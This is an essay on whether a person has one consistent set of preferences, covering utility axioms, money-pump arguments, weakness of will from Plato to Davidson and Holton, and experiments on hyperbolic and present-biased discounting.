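# Conflict among a person's own motives, and models of the mind as several agents

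## What would it mean for a person to have one set of preferences?

A person is in inner conflict when her own motives favour incompatible actions. For example, a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes on her way to work, though nobody forces her and she knows what smoking does to the lungs. That evening she sincerely tells a friend that she wants to quit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), philosophers from Plato onwards have compared such a person to a state whose citizens disagree. Economists usually treat her as a single chooser with one consistent ranking of the things she could have. To judge between these views, we need to know what makes a ranking consistent, which is a more exact idea than the everyday word "want" conveys.

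### From wants to numbers

A preference is a comparison between options. The smoker prefers X to Y if she considers X better than Y. "I want to quit" does not state a preference in this sense, because it leaves out the alternative. She may prefer a life without cigarettes to a life with them, and also prefer one cigarette this morning to none. These comparisons concern different pairs of options, so they do not appear to contradict each other.

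A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Such a function can exist only if her ranking is complete (she can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). The numbers show only the order of her preferences, not amounts of pleasure, so 1, 2, 3 would serve as well as 1, 20, 300. Economists once took pleasure as basic and derived preference from it, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Calling someone a utility maximiser therefore means only that she picks the outcome she ranks highest.

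An observer could try to discover that ranking from the smoker's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and leave out mental states altogether. In the simplest version of this idea, called revealed preference, X counts as at least as good as Y for the smoker if she chooses X when Y is also available. She bought the packet when she could have kept her money, so she revealed a preference for the packet. What she tells her friend is either ignored or treated as one more piece of behaviour.

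According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps the behavioural reading but concedes that it needs a limited appeal to the mind to describe the options an agent is choosing between. For example, "a packet of cigarettes" and "my last packet before I quit" can describe the same object but may be different options for the smoker.

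### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The smoker does not choose lung disease. She chooses a higher chance of it, so her ranking has to cover lotteries, that is, lists of outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions on such a ranking. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, there are four:

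- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks L₁ at least as high as L₂, and L₂ at least as high as L₃, she ranks L₁ at least as high as L₃.
- Continuity: if L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between L₂ and a gamble that yields L₁ with probability p and L₃ otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers L₁ to L₂, she still does so after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

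Anyone who satisfies all four ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

for some function u over outcomes. Her preferences fix u except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem thus delivers more than an order, since the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes now have a meaning.

The proof derives the function u from the preferences, so it gives no reason to think that a brain stores or computes u. Decision theorists disagree about whether utility corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or merely summarises preferences. The axioms also don't rule out a preference for smoking. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, and require only that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without violating the other conditions.

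### What a cycle costs

The usual argument for transitivity is that a dealer can keep taking money from anyone whose preferences run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments*, which defends the axioms this way, gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and then she prefers three because it is sweeter. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

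Suppose she holds the cup with one lump and would pay 1 unit of money for each swap to a cup she prefers. The dealer offers her three lumps for 1 unit, and she accepts. He then offers two lumps for another unit, and one lump for a third, and she accepts both times. She now holds the cup she started with but is 3 units poorer, and the dealer can begin again.

A buyer who foresees the whole sequence of trades can avoid the loss. She knows that if she takes the two-lump cup she will go on to buy back the one-lump cup, and she would rather have three lumps than that, so she stops after the first trade. But she can still lose money in a different sequence. The dealer asks for 1 unit at the outset to leave her alone with her one-lump cup. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps free, and if she refuses those, three lumps free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take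 three lumps over one. She prefers two lumps to three, so she would accept the two lumps at the offer before. Refusing to pay therefore means ending with two lumps, and she prefers one lump minus 1 unit. She pays, although she could have kept the same cup for nothing by turning down every offer.

The coffee drinker's preferences stay constant throughout, which separates her from a smoker who throws away half a packet every evening and buys a new one every morning. The smoker also loses money and ends where she began, but her ranking may be transitive each evening and transitive each morning. Her losses would then come from a change of preference over time, and the money pump argument would not apply to her, because it concerns a ranking held at one time.

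### Conflicting desires and incoherent preferences

A person can have competing desires and still have a single utility function. Suppose someone wants a slice of cake for its taste but also wants to stay healthy. If she values the taste at 5 and the harm to her health at −3, eating the cake scores 2 and refusing it scores 0, so she eats it, with some regret about the harm. If her doctor then tells her that the harm is greater than she thought, say −7, eating the cake scores −2, so she refuses it, with some regret about missing the taste. She feels torn both times, but the same function accounts for both choices. Decision theorists call a ranking by one aspect, such as taste, a partial preference, and the ranking with everything considered a total preference. Adding up the values works only if the aspects are suitably independent of one another.

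The coffee drinker has the same two desires, for taste and for health, but hers produce a cycle because they combine differently. Which one determines her choice depends on the pair of options she is offered. A majority vote among a person's considerations can go wrong in a similar way. Some writers doubt that people have a standing rule for combining desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons come without weights and that a person assigns the weights in deciding. If he is right, some total preferences do not exist until a choice requires them, so there is no fixed function to discover beforehand.

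The smoker might be no more puzzling than the cake eater. Perhaps she values one cigarette more than she minds the small harm it does, and her wish to quit is her remaining regret about that harm. Showing otherwise would require behaviour that a fixed set of preferences does not readily explain.

One possible sign that a person lacks a single set of preferences is that her ranking changes although she has learned nothing new. On Sunday a smoker prefers a Monday without cigarettes to a Monday with them, and on Monday morning she prefers the reverse. Her craving on Monday doesn't reconcile the two rankings. Under a fixed set of preferences, cigarettes can be worth more to her when she craves them, but she knew on Sunday that the craving was coming, so Sunday's ranking should already have allowed for it.

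In *Present-Bias and Time-Inconsistency I*, the economist Crawford (2015) describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues that comes close to isolating such a change. They asked 13 long-time heroin addicts, who regularly received a dose of a heroin substitute, what they would pay for a second dose. The participants would always take it right after a regular dose, when they were already satiated. For a second dose five days later, they offered $35 if they had just had their regular dose and $60 if they were still waiting for it. For a second dose the same day, the figures were $50 and $75. The sample is small, but the comparison of $35 with $60 is informative because the drug, the delay and the state in which they would take it were all the same, and only their craving when asked differed. The participants' choices give four prices, and we can't tell from those choices which price is the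 true one. Crawford favours the $35 because he thinks craving and immediacy both distort judgement, and he adds that economists were the ones who got to define "bias".

Paying to remove one's own options is even harder to reconcile with a fixed function. The best item in a set is at least as good as the best item in any smaller set within it, so a person who will always choose by her present ranking gains nothing from deleting an item and should pay nothing to do so. Yet Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Decision Theory*, reports Wertenbroch's finding that consumers tended to buy tempting goods in small packages and gave up the volume discount. A smoker who buys single packets when a carton is cheaper per cigarette fits this pattern, but she may just be short of cash, so this kind of evidence needs careful interpretation.

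A person can also give conflicting answers at the same moment. A utility function assigns each outcome only one number at any given time, so two sincere and opposite answers to the same question leave it undefined. A smoker who mutters "I shouldn't" while paying for cigarettes is weak evidence of such a conflict, because her words may express a judgement about smoking in general and her purchase a preference about this morning.

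### Rescue by redescription

An economist who wants to keep a single function can reply to all of these cases that the observer described the outcomes too coarsely. This reply is at its most reasonable in an example from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A guest takes the small slice of cake when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered. No ranking of slices by size yields both choices. But she never takes the largest slice, out of politeness, and her choices are consistent once the outcomes are described as "the largest slice" and "the next-to-largest slice".

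The smoker's options can be redescribed in the same way. "A cigarette on Monday, as seen from Sunday" and "a cigarette now, in the grip of craving" become different outcomes, which one function can rank differently. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can explain even addiction, habit and fashion, with only prices and incomes changing, though they didn't redescribe outcomes in quite this way.

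Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the drawbacks of such rescues and quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without constraints on how one interprets outcomes "the theory becomes empty". A ranking can predict choices because the same outcomes recur. Someone who chose A over B, and B over C, should choose A over C. If every outcome is labelled with the moment and mood of choosing, no outcome recurs, so no later choice can conflict with an earlier one. The smoker's function then fits everything she has done but can't predict what she will do tomorrow. The money pump argument also fails, since the coffee drinker can claim to dislike "one lump, paid for when I could have kept it free".

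Philosophers have proposed limits, for instance that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, or only if the agent actually does. Baccelli and Mongin find these of little help and set a stiffer test: develop the new description into a proper theory, and see whether it both keeps the axiom and yields the awkward choices. Politeness passes imperfectly. Regret fails in the case for which its defenders most often invoke it, a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He thought it reasonable to take 100 million francs for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and also to take a 10% chance of 500 million over an 11% chance of 100 million. By the expected-utility formula the first choice requires

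0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0),

and the second requires the reverse. The rescue is to distinguish "nothing, with regret at having given up a certainty" from plain "nothing". When Baccelli and Mongin apply worked-out theories of regret and disappointment, they can either keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but they cannot do both. For the smoker, the lesson is that a label such as "while craving" explains her purchase only if it comes with an account of craving that could turn out false.

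### Time and consistency

Dates can matter to a person without emptying the theory, provided they enter by a fixed rule. Samuelson supplied the standard one in 1937. Under exponential discounting, a reward worth v now is worth

v / (1 + r)ᵗ

at a delay of t periods, where r is a constant discount rate. Each further period of waiting removes the same proportion of the value. Suppose someone prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week, which means that her r is above 50% a week. She must then also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks, because the extra 25 weeks divide both sides by the same amount.

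The result is time consistency: a plan preferred now is still preferred later if nothing new is learned. Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that, if only the delay from the present counts, exponential discounting is the sole rule with this property. (Hyperbolic discounting, under which value falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards, lacks it.)

A person can be time-consistent and still very impatient. A smoker who discounts the future steeply enough may smoke all her life, care little about an illness thirty years off, and never plan to stop. Crawford says one would never hear an exponential discounter say "Next month, I'll quit smoking". If quitting will be worth it next month, it is worth even more today, other things being equal. Other things are not always equal, though, since next month may be less stressful.

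The exponential rule also has trouble fitting people's impatience over both a day and a year. Crawford notes that many people seem to favour today over tomorrow by at least 1%. Under the exponential rule, that rate compounds daily, so 100 units of utility a year away would be worth about 2.6 now (100 × 0.99³⁶⁵), but hardly anyone who saves for a holiday is that impatient.

### Three meanings of "part"

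People who say that part of them wants a cigarette may mean different things. Often they mean a drive, such as the craving for nicotine. A drive is a source of motivation, like hunger, fear or ambition, that pushes a person towards a particular kind of outcome. It has no beliefs or plans, and a person can have any number of drives and still have a single utility function, as the cake eater did with taste and health.

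Economists who write about "early and later selves", as Crawford does, instead mean temporary states of preference. The whole person ranks the options one way on Sunday and another way on Monday, and on Monday the smoker still remembers Sunday's decision. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and treated a person as a succession of overlapping selves. On this view, discounting one's own future preferences may be as rational as discounting a stranger's. Even so, these selves do not compete for control at the same time.

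A subagent would be a part of a person that has its own goals and information and uses them to choose actions. The claim that a person has subagents is much stronger than the claim that her preferences reverse, so a reversal between Sunday and Monday does not establish it. Good evidence for subagents would be two sets of goals at work at once, with one part acting on information that the other lacks. The smoker's case does not provide this, because she uses the same knowledge of the shop, the price and the risk when she buys the packet and when she regrets it.

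## Can a person knowingly act against their own better judgement?

Suppose a smoker at the till mutters "I shouldn't" about buying this particular packet, not about smoking in general. She has weighed the pleasure against the harm, and nobody is pressuring her. If she still buys the packet, she acts freely and knowingly against her judgement of what is best. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and some deny that it ever happens.

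The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) compares two choices to show why acting against one's better judgement is puzzling. Julie picks the more expensive of two holidays, which isn't odd, since a week in Paris may be worth the extra money. But when Joseph does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered, we start to doubt that he is really convinced, because that judgement already takes into account every advantage that might have explained his choice.

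Akrasia also requires the judgement and the action to conflict at the same moment. A smoker who decides at the till that the cigarettes are worth it after all has changed her mind, which is not akrasia.

### Socrates' denial

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates attacks the common opinion that people know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. He starts by asking why people call some pleasures bad. Drink is pleasant at the time, so people must call it bad because of the disease and poverty that follow. Surgery and military training are painful, but people call them good because they later bring health and safety. Socrates claims that most people could name no standard for these judgements except pleasure and pain, and that for them "good" therefore amounts to "pleasant" and "bad" to "painful".

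Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "good", so the claim becomes "She does what is bad, knowing it is bad, because good overcomes her". The good must be smaller than the bad, or she would have made no mistake. So she knowingly accepts a larger bad for a smaller good, which Socrates finds absurd. If the smoker puts the pleasure at 5 and the later harm at −8, and cares about nothing else, she has no reason to prefer smoking, which totals −3, to not smoking, which totals 0.

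Plato's Socrates concludes that a person who yields to pleasure must have misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain involved. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, just as near objects do, so an art of measurement would prevent the error. He infers that yielding to pleasure is simply ignorance, and that no one willingly pursues what they think is bad.

Protagoras doubts at the outset that everything pleasant is good, but the argument would work with any single scale of value. It depends more heavily on the assumption that a pleasure's nearness can change what a person does only by changing her estimate of its value. A person who knows from measuring that two trees are the same height still sees the nearer one as taller. A craving for a cigarette within reach might likewise persist after she has correctly weighed its value. Socrates says that measurement would stop the appearance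 from affecting what she does, but he doesn't show this.

### Plato's divided soul

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato gives Socrates a different view, based on the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while waving his arms does not violate this principle, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. Similarly, an archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it towards him with the other.

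Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. Plato takes wanting and refusing to be opposites, so he infers that one part of the soul urges the person to drink and a different part, which calculates, forbids it. He insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for *good* drink. This removes the link between desire and judgement that the argument in the *Protagoras* relied on. If thirst doesn't depend on any view about what is good, it can persist when the person judges that drinking would be bad.

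Plato uses the story of Leontius to introduce a third part of the soul, spirit. Walking up to Athens, Leontius notices corpses at the place of execution and wants to look, but is also disgusted at the idea. He covers his head for a while, then runs up to the bodies and angrily tells his eyes to "take your fill of the fine spectacle". Plato attributes this anger to spirit, which can fight appetite and usually sides with reason.

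The principle about opposites is hard to dispute, but it may not apply to desires. A boat can't move north and south at once, but a current can push it north while the wind pushes it south, and this doesn't require the boat to have two parts. Wanting to drink and wanting not to drink seem more like the two pushes than the two movements. The argument could also imply too many parts. Someone who wants both to sleep and to eat has opposed appetites, and Plato would not want to split appetite each time this happens. Appetite also does no reasoning in his thirst example, so it is closer to a drive than to a subagent.

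### Aristotle on knowledge that a person has but does not use

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle tries to keep some of Socrates' denial without contradicting what people plainly do. He points out that "know" can mean having knowledge or using it. A sleeping geometer knows geometry but isn't using that knowledge. Acting against what one knows would be strange only if one were using the knowledge at the time.

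He applies this to reasoning that combines a general belief with a particular one. Someone may believe that dry food is good for all human beings, yet lack or fail to use the belief that this food is dry. Temptation can compound the problem by adding a rival line of thought. A person may have a general belief that rules out tasting something sweet, but also believe that everything sweet is pleasant and that this food is sweet. If she has an appetite for sweet things, it moves her towards the food. The two general beliefs don't contradict each other, so the conflict is between her appetite and her reason.

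Aristotle compares a person who acts against her better judgement to someone asleep, mad or drunk. Her saying "I shouldn't" is little proof that she is using what she knows, because drunk people can recite the verses of Empedocles, a philosopher-poet, without using any knowledge of what they mean. Aristotle concedes to Socrates that passion does not overpower her general knowledge, but he thinks she loses her grasp of the particular case.

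This explains the dieter who has eaten half a cake before she thinks about her diet. It fits less well with Aristotle's own distinction between impetuous and weak people, because the weak deliberate and then fail to act on their decision. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a calmer case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. At a college dinner, he is tempted to take two segments of an ice-cream dessert that has one per guest, and he does so, possibly against his principles. He doesn't snatch or gobble, and he wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse".

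### Davidson's principles

In 1952, R. M. Hare revived Socrates' denial that people can knowingly act against their better judgement. He held that anyone who sincerely judges "I ought to do A" accepts a command to herself, "Let me do A", and that accepting a command means obeying it if one can. On his view, the smoker who buys the packet either cannot help it or is only reporting what other people think she ought to do. Austin's dinner guest seems to fit neither description. But Hare thought it was worse to deny any special link between judging an action best and doing it, because choosing a worse action would then be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest and picking up another.

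Donald Davidson tried to avoid both positions in his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?". *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* presents his problem as three claims that seem unable to be true together. In simpler words, they are:

- P1: If a person wants to do A more than B, and believes she is free to do either, she will do A if she intentionally does one of them.
- P2: If she judges that A would be better than B, she wants to do A more than B.
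- P3: People sometimes act akratically.

P2 implies that the smoker who judges it better to abstain wants to abstain more than she wants to smoke. P1 implies that she then won't intentionally smoke, yet P3 allows that she might.

Davidson's solution is to distinguish two kinds of judgement. When people deliberate, they make judgements of the form "in light of r, A is better than B", where r is a consideration such as the cost or the risk to health. These judgements can favour different options without contradicting each other. The broadest, which Davidson calls an all-things-considered judgement, takes in every consideration the person thinks relevant. It is still relative to a set of reasons, and it does not logically entail the second kind of judgement, the unconditional "A is better than B". The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a detective who sees that his evidence points on balance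 to Colonel Mustard but hasn't concluded that Mustard did it.

P2 concerns only unconditional judgements. So the smoker can judge that abstaining is better in light of all her reasons without judging unconditionally that it is better. As Tenenbaum explains, Davidson thinks that by smoking she judges unconditionally that smoking is better. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational by her own standards because she violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to perform the action they judge best on all the available relevant reasons.

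Some philosophers deny that akrasia is always irrational. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily thinks it best to finish a chemistry doctorate and discounts her growing misery, then quits on impulse. If she has no talent for chemistry and her other beliefs and desires favour leaving, the mistake may have been her judgement rather than quitting.

A more common objection is that Davidson has explained the wrong thing. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says that it would be best to abstain, and that he is drinking anyway. He doesn't seem to be withholding a conclusion, as the detective is, yet Davidson has to say that he is. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrases the problem, and that P2 should be given up. Alfred Mele also rejects a strict link between judging and wanting, because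 he holds that a desire's strength may not match the person's evaluation of its object, for instance when a reward seems close. Giving up P2 looks like the better option, provided that a weaker claim replaces it, such as that judging an action best usually strengthens the desire to do it but doesn't always make that desire the strongest.

### Why Davidson divided the mind

Davidson (2004), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, first published in 1982, calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". Only something that has reasons can be irrational, so a falling stone can't be. The smoker has reasons, and she also accepts that she should act on her best judgement, which Davidson calls the principle of continence. Her craving gives her a reason to smoke and causes her to ignore the principle, but it gives her no reason to think the principle mistaken.

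This kind of causation is common between two people. A baker who wants customers puts warm bread in the window, and a passer-by wants some. The baker's desire causes the passer-by's desire without being the passer-by's reason for it. Davidson thought that irrationality requires something similar within one mind, so he proposed that the mind has partly independent parts. Mental states within a part support one another as reasons, but a state in one part can cause a state in another without being a reason for it.

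Davidson did not mean these parts to be opposing forces of reason and passion, and he denied that a division of the mind needs a little agent inside it. But *Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?* asks why he then wrote that "parts of the mind are in important respects like people". *Davidson on Actions*, a thesis that defends the partition, argues that it only keeps two inconsistent attitudes apart, so that a person could hold both without bringing them together and noticing the conflict.

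John Heil doubts that akrasia needs even this. In a passage that *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes and disputes, he considers someone who insults a student against his better judgement. The person ranks the desire to insult low among his reasons, but it motivates him more strongly than its rank would suggest. A defender of Davidson can answer that this explains the insult but not why the person disregards a principle he accepts. But the strength of the desire might explain that too.

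Masako Ota (太田雅子, 2005), in a paper on how to explain irrational beliefs, also objects that the partition is hard to reconcile with Davidson's own theory of mind. As a holist, Davidson thought a state counts as a belief only because of its rational connections with the person's other states. The more of those connections the partition cuts, the less reason he has to call the states behind it beliefs.

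### Weakness or compulsion?

Gary Watson, in "Skepticism about Weakness of Will" (1977), questioned whether people who act against their better judgement act freely. Suppose the smoker judges that she should resist a cigarette but smokes it anyway. If she chose not to resist, she apparently decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, so she changed her judgement. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she made a different kind of mistake from weakness of will. The remaining explanation is that she was unable to resist, but then it is unclear how she differs from someone acting under compulsion. Watson answered that weak-willed people give in to desires that normal self-control would have overcome, whereas compulsive desires would defeat even normal self-control. On this view, weak-willed people are no more able to resist at the time than compulsive people, but they fall short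 of the self-control we expect of people.

One reply is that she would have put the packet back if her doctor had walked into the shop, so she had some control over what she did. But the doctor's arrival would have given her another motive, so it doesn't follow that she could have resisted with only the motives she had. However, people often fail to use abilities they have, as when a good speller makes a slip, and Watson needs a reason to think self-control is different. Austin's calm dinner guest makes it hard to believe that everyone who acts against their better judgement is unable to resist, though some addicts may be.

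### Broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution, and that philosophers had instead been studying akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgement. A resolution is an intention that a person forms in order to withstand temptations she expects. A runner who resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday is weak-willed if she stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she has broken her leg. A smoker who thinks she should quit but has never resolved to do so is akratic without being weak-willed. Holton's account doesn't require the runner to be in conflict at any single moment, since she may have convinced herself that rest is best by the time she decides to stay at home.

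Holton also claimed that this is what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will", and Mele tested the claim on students. When he asked for a definition, about 15% mentioned acting against what one believes one should do, and only one student mentioned acting against a decision or resolution. Mele also described a man who judges it best to stop smoking, never quite decides to, and lights up the next morning. About 80% agreed that the man displayed some weakness of will. When Mele reworded the statement to say that the man did *not* display any, only 58% disagreed, which suggests that the wording had a large effect.

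In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) ran more controlled studies. In one, 97 people each read one of four stories about different characters, including a dieter who eats doughnuts and a wife who starts an affair. To rule out effects of the subject matter, a second study gave 274 students versions of a single story about a man who wants to go skydiving against medical advice. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

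| The character acts against | Varied stories | Skydiving story |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Each kind of violation raised the ratings, but neither was enough on its own for clear agreement. May and Holton conclude that the ordinary notion has no strict definition and is more like a cluster of typical features, so Holton gave up his earlier claim about usage. The low ratings for skydiving suggested to them that moral disapproval also affects the ratings. In a third study, with 117 students, a man who abandons his evening's reading got higher ratings if he went out to pick fights (5.73) than if he went to see a film (5.23). Doucet and Turri, in *Non-psychological weakness of will*, likewise conclude from five experiments that ordinary attributions are not purely psychological.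 If people call someone weak-willed partly because they dislike what he did, their usage is a poor guide to how his mind works. Acting against one's judgement is still different from abandoning a resolution, whichever counts as weakness of will.

### From akrasia to several agents

Suppose akrasia does occur, and the smoker freely buys her cigarettes while convinced that she should not. Her motives then conflict with her judgement. To conclude that she contains several agents, we need the further premise that whenever someone acts intentionally, some agent judged that action best. Given that premise, since the smoker judged against buying the cigarettes, another agent inside her must have judged it best.

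The premise that each part of a person acts on its own best judgement is Socrates' principle, applied to the parts instead of the whole. But anyone who accepts akrasia has rejected the principle for people, and needs a reason to think it true of their parts. If a part can act against its own judgement, then by the same reasoning it must be divided into further parts, and so on without end. If a part can act on a strong desire without judging the action best, then so can a person, and dividing the person into several agents does not help explain akrasia.

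These cases also don't show one part of a person acting on information that another part lacks, which would be better evidence for subagents. Leontius's curiosity and anger are responses to the same corpses. Aristotle's tempted person is closer to such a case, because he fails to use knowledge he has, but Aristotle attributes this failure to a temporary state of the whole person, like drunkenness.

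Akrasia is a more direct problem for revealed preference, because the smoker buys the packet even as she judges that it would be better not to. One utility function could predict what she buys and another could express what she thinks best, but no single function could do both.

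## Do preferences reverse as a reward draws near?

Researchers cannot easily establish whether the smoker at the till judges that she should leave the packet, because only she has access to that judgement. A change of preference over time is easier to test. An experimenter can offer people a choice between a smaller reward and a larger, later one while both are far off, and repeat the offer when the smaller one is close. Anyone who switches from the larger reward to the smaller one without having learned anything new has time-inconsistent preferences.

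### Hyperbolic discounting

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, attributes such switches to the way people and other animals discount delayed rewards. On his account, a reward A at a delay of t has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kt),

where k is the degree of impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting. If k is 1 per day, the first day of waiting takes away half of a reward's value, but the eleventh day takes away only a twelfth of what remains.

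Suppose a person with this k can choose between 50 units on a certain day and 100 units two days later. On the day the smaller reward is due, it is worth 50 to her and the larger one is worth 100/(1 + 2), or 33.3, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the larger one 100/13, or 7.7, so she plans to wait for the 100. Her preference switches one day before the smaller reward is due, when each is worth 25.

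An exponential discounter never switches, as the earlier choice between 10 and 15 units showed. If each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by δ, the 100 units are always worth 2δ² times as much as the 50. At every distance, she prefers the 100 units if δ is above about 0.71 and the 50 if it is below that.

A hyperbolic discounter applies the same formula, with the same discount parameter k, every day but still abandons her own plan, so the formula can explain a preference reversal without subagents.

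### Present bias

Economists more often use a model with two parameters, β and δ. A reward A is worth A if it comes now and βδᵗA if it comes after a delay of t. β lies between 0 and 1 and applies equally to every future date, so a lower β means a stronger present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the model in 1968 to describe how a generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants. David Laibson applied it to a single person's saving in 1997.

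The table compares the three rules. Each cell gives the value of the 50 units, then the value of the 100 units that come two days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Exponential (δ = 0.8) | β-δ (β = 0.4, δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 and 7.7 | 5.4 and 6.9 | 20 and 40 |
| 5 | 8.3 and 12.5 | 16.4 and 21.0 | 20 and 40 |
| 1 | 25 and 25 | 40 and 51.2 | 20 and 40 |
| 0 | 50 and 33.3 | 50 and 64 | 50 and 40 |

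In the β-δ model, a person switches only when the smaller reward becomes immediate, because until then β lowers both values by the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter can switch much earlier. If the 100 units came ten days after the 50, rather than two days, she would switch nine days before the 50 was due. Cheung (2024) therefore describes the hyperbolic pattern as diminishing impatience and uses "present biased" only for the β-δ pattern.

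The β-δ model also needs an assumption about how long "now" lasts. *How Soon is Now?* reports a laboratory experiment in Kenya in which 494 people divided money between dates. The researchers sent the earliest payments to participants' phones either straight after the session or at the close of the business day. They found present bias, with β between 0.902 and 0.924, only when the money arrived straight away. A delay of a few hours removed the effect, which fits a special weight on the present better than it fits a smooth curve measured in weeks or months.

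### Reversals in pigeons and people

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) let six hungry pigeons choose between two keys. One key gave 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and the other gave 4 seconds of access after a delay 4 seconds longer. Each trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the sooner food did not make the next trial start any earlier.

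When the sooner food was almost immediate, all six birds preferred it. The researchers then lengthened both delays equally, by up to 12 seconds, and all six came to choose the larger, later reward on most or all trials. Each bird switched when the delay to the sooner food was somewhere between 0.01 and 8 seconds. With k = 1 per second, the hyperbolic formula gives a switch at 3 seconds. When the researchers made the sooner food almost immediate again, four birds returned to it, but two kept choosing the larger reward. The experiment took 11 months, so those two may have learned a habit of waiting. In *Preference reversal and self control*, Green, Fisher and colleagues (1981) also found a reversal when they varied the amount and delay of pigeons' rewards.

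People also reverse their preferences as rewards draw near. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people real rewards at various delays. As the delays to both rewards shortened, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one. Ainslie notes that people also showed this pattern for relief from a loud noise and for money at delays of weeks or more, but not when experimenters paid out small sums within a single session.

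This exception makes sense if people discount pleasure and discomfort more than they discount money. Participants can't spend the coins they receive until the session ends, but silence is pleasant immediately. Crawford describes an experiment in which McClure and colleagues offered juice to very thirsty participants. When the choice was between juice immediately and twice as much in five minutes, 60% chose the smaller amount. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30% did.

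Other experimenters have used pairs of goods that differ in when their benefits and costs arrive. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman asked people to choose from 24 films, some light and some serious. For the same evening, 66% picked a light film, compared with 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, an overwhelming majority chose a healthy snack for the following week, and an overwhelming majority chose an unhealthy one to eat immediately.

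In these two experiments both options arrive on the same date, so participants weren't choosing between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. The formula still applies if we divide each option into its consequences. Chocolate gives pleasure when eaten and may harm health later. A week ahead, both consequences are distant, but on the day only the harm is. The film results may also have another explanation, which is that people choosing films for several evenings want some variety.

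### Shifting the dates and letting time pass

A preference reversal is a change of ranking caused by the passing of time, but in many experiments researchers ask people about near and distant rewards in a single sitting. Someone might say today that she prefers $100 now to $110 in a week, and also $110 in five weeks to $100 in four. Her answers suggest that in four weeks she will take the $100, but the researchers haven't observed her doing so.

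Yoram Halevy examined this inference in a 2015 article in *Econometrica*. He distinguished three properties:

- Stationarity: her ranking of two dated rewards stays the same if the experimenter moves both dates by the same amount.
- Time invariance: she ranks "$100 now or $110 in a week" the same way on whichever date she faces it.
- Time consistency: she ranks two dated rewards the same way when their dates arrive as she did beforehand.

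Any two of these properties imply the third. The person choosing between $100 and $110 violates stationarity, so she will break her plan if her preferences are time-invariant. If she is more patient in four weeks, perhaps because she has been paid by then, she may keep to it.

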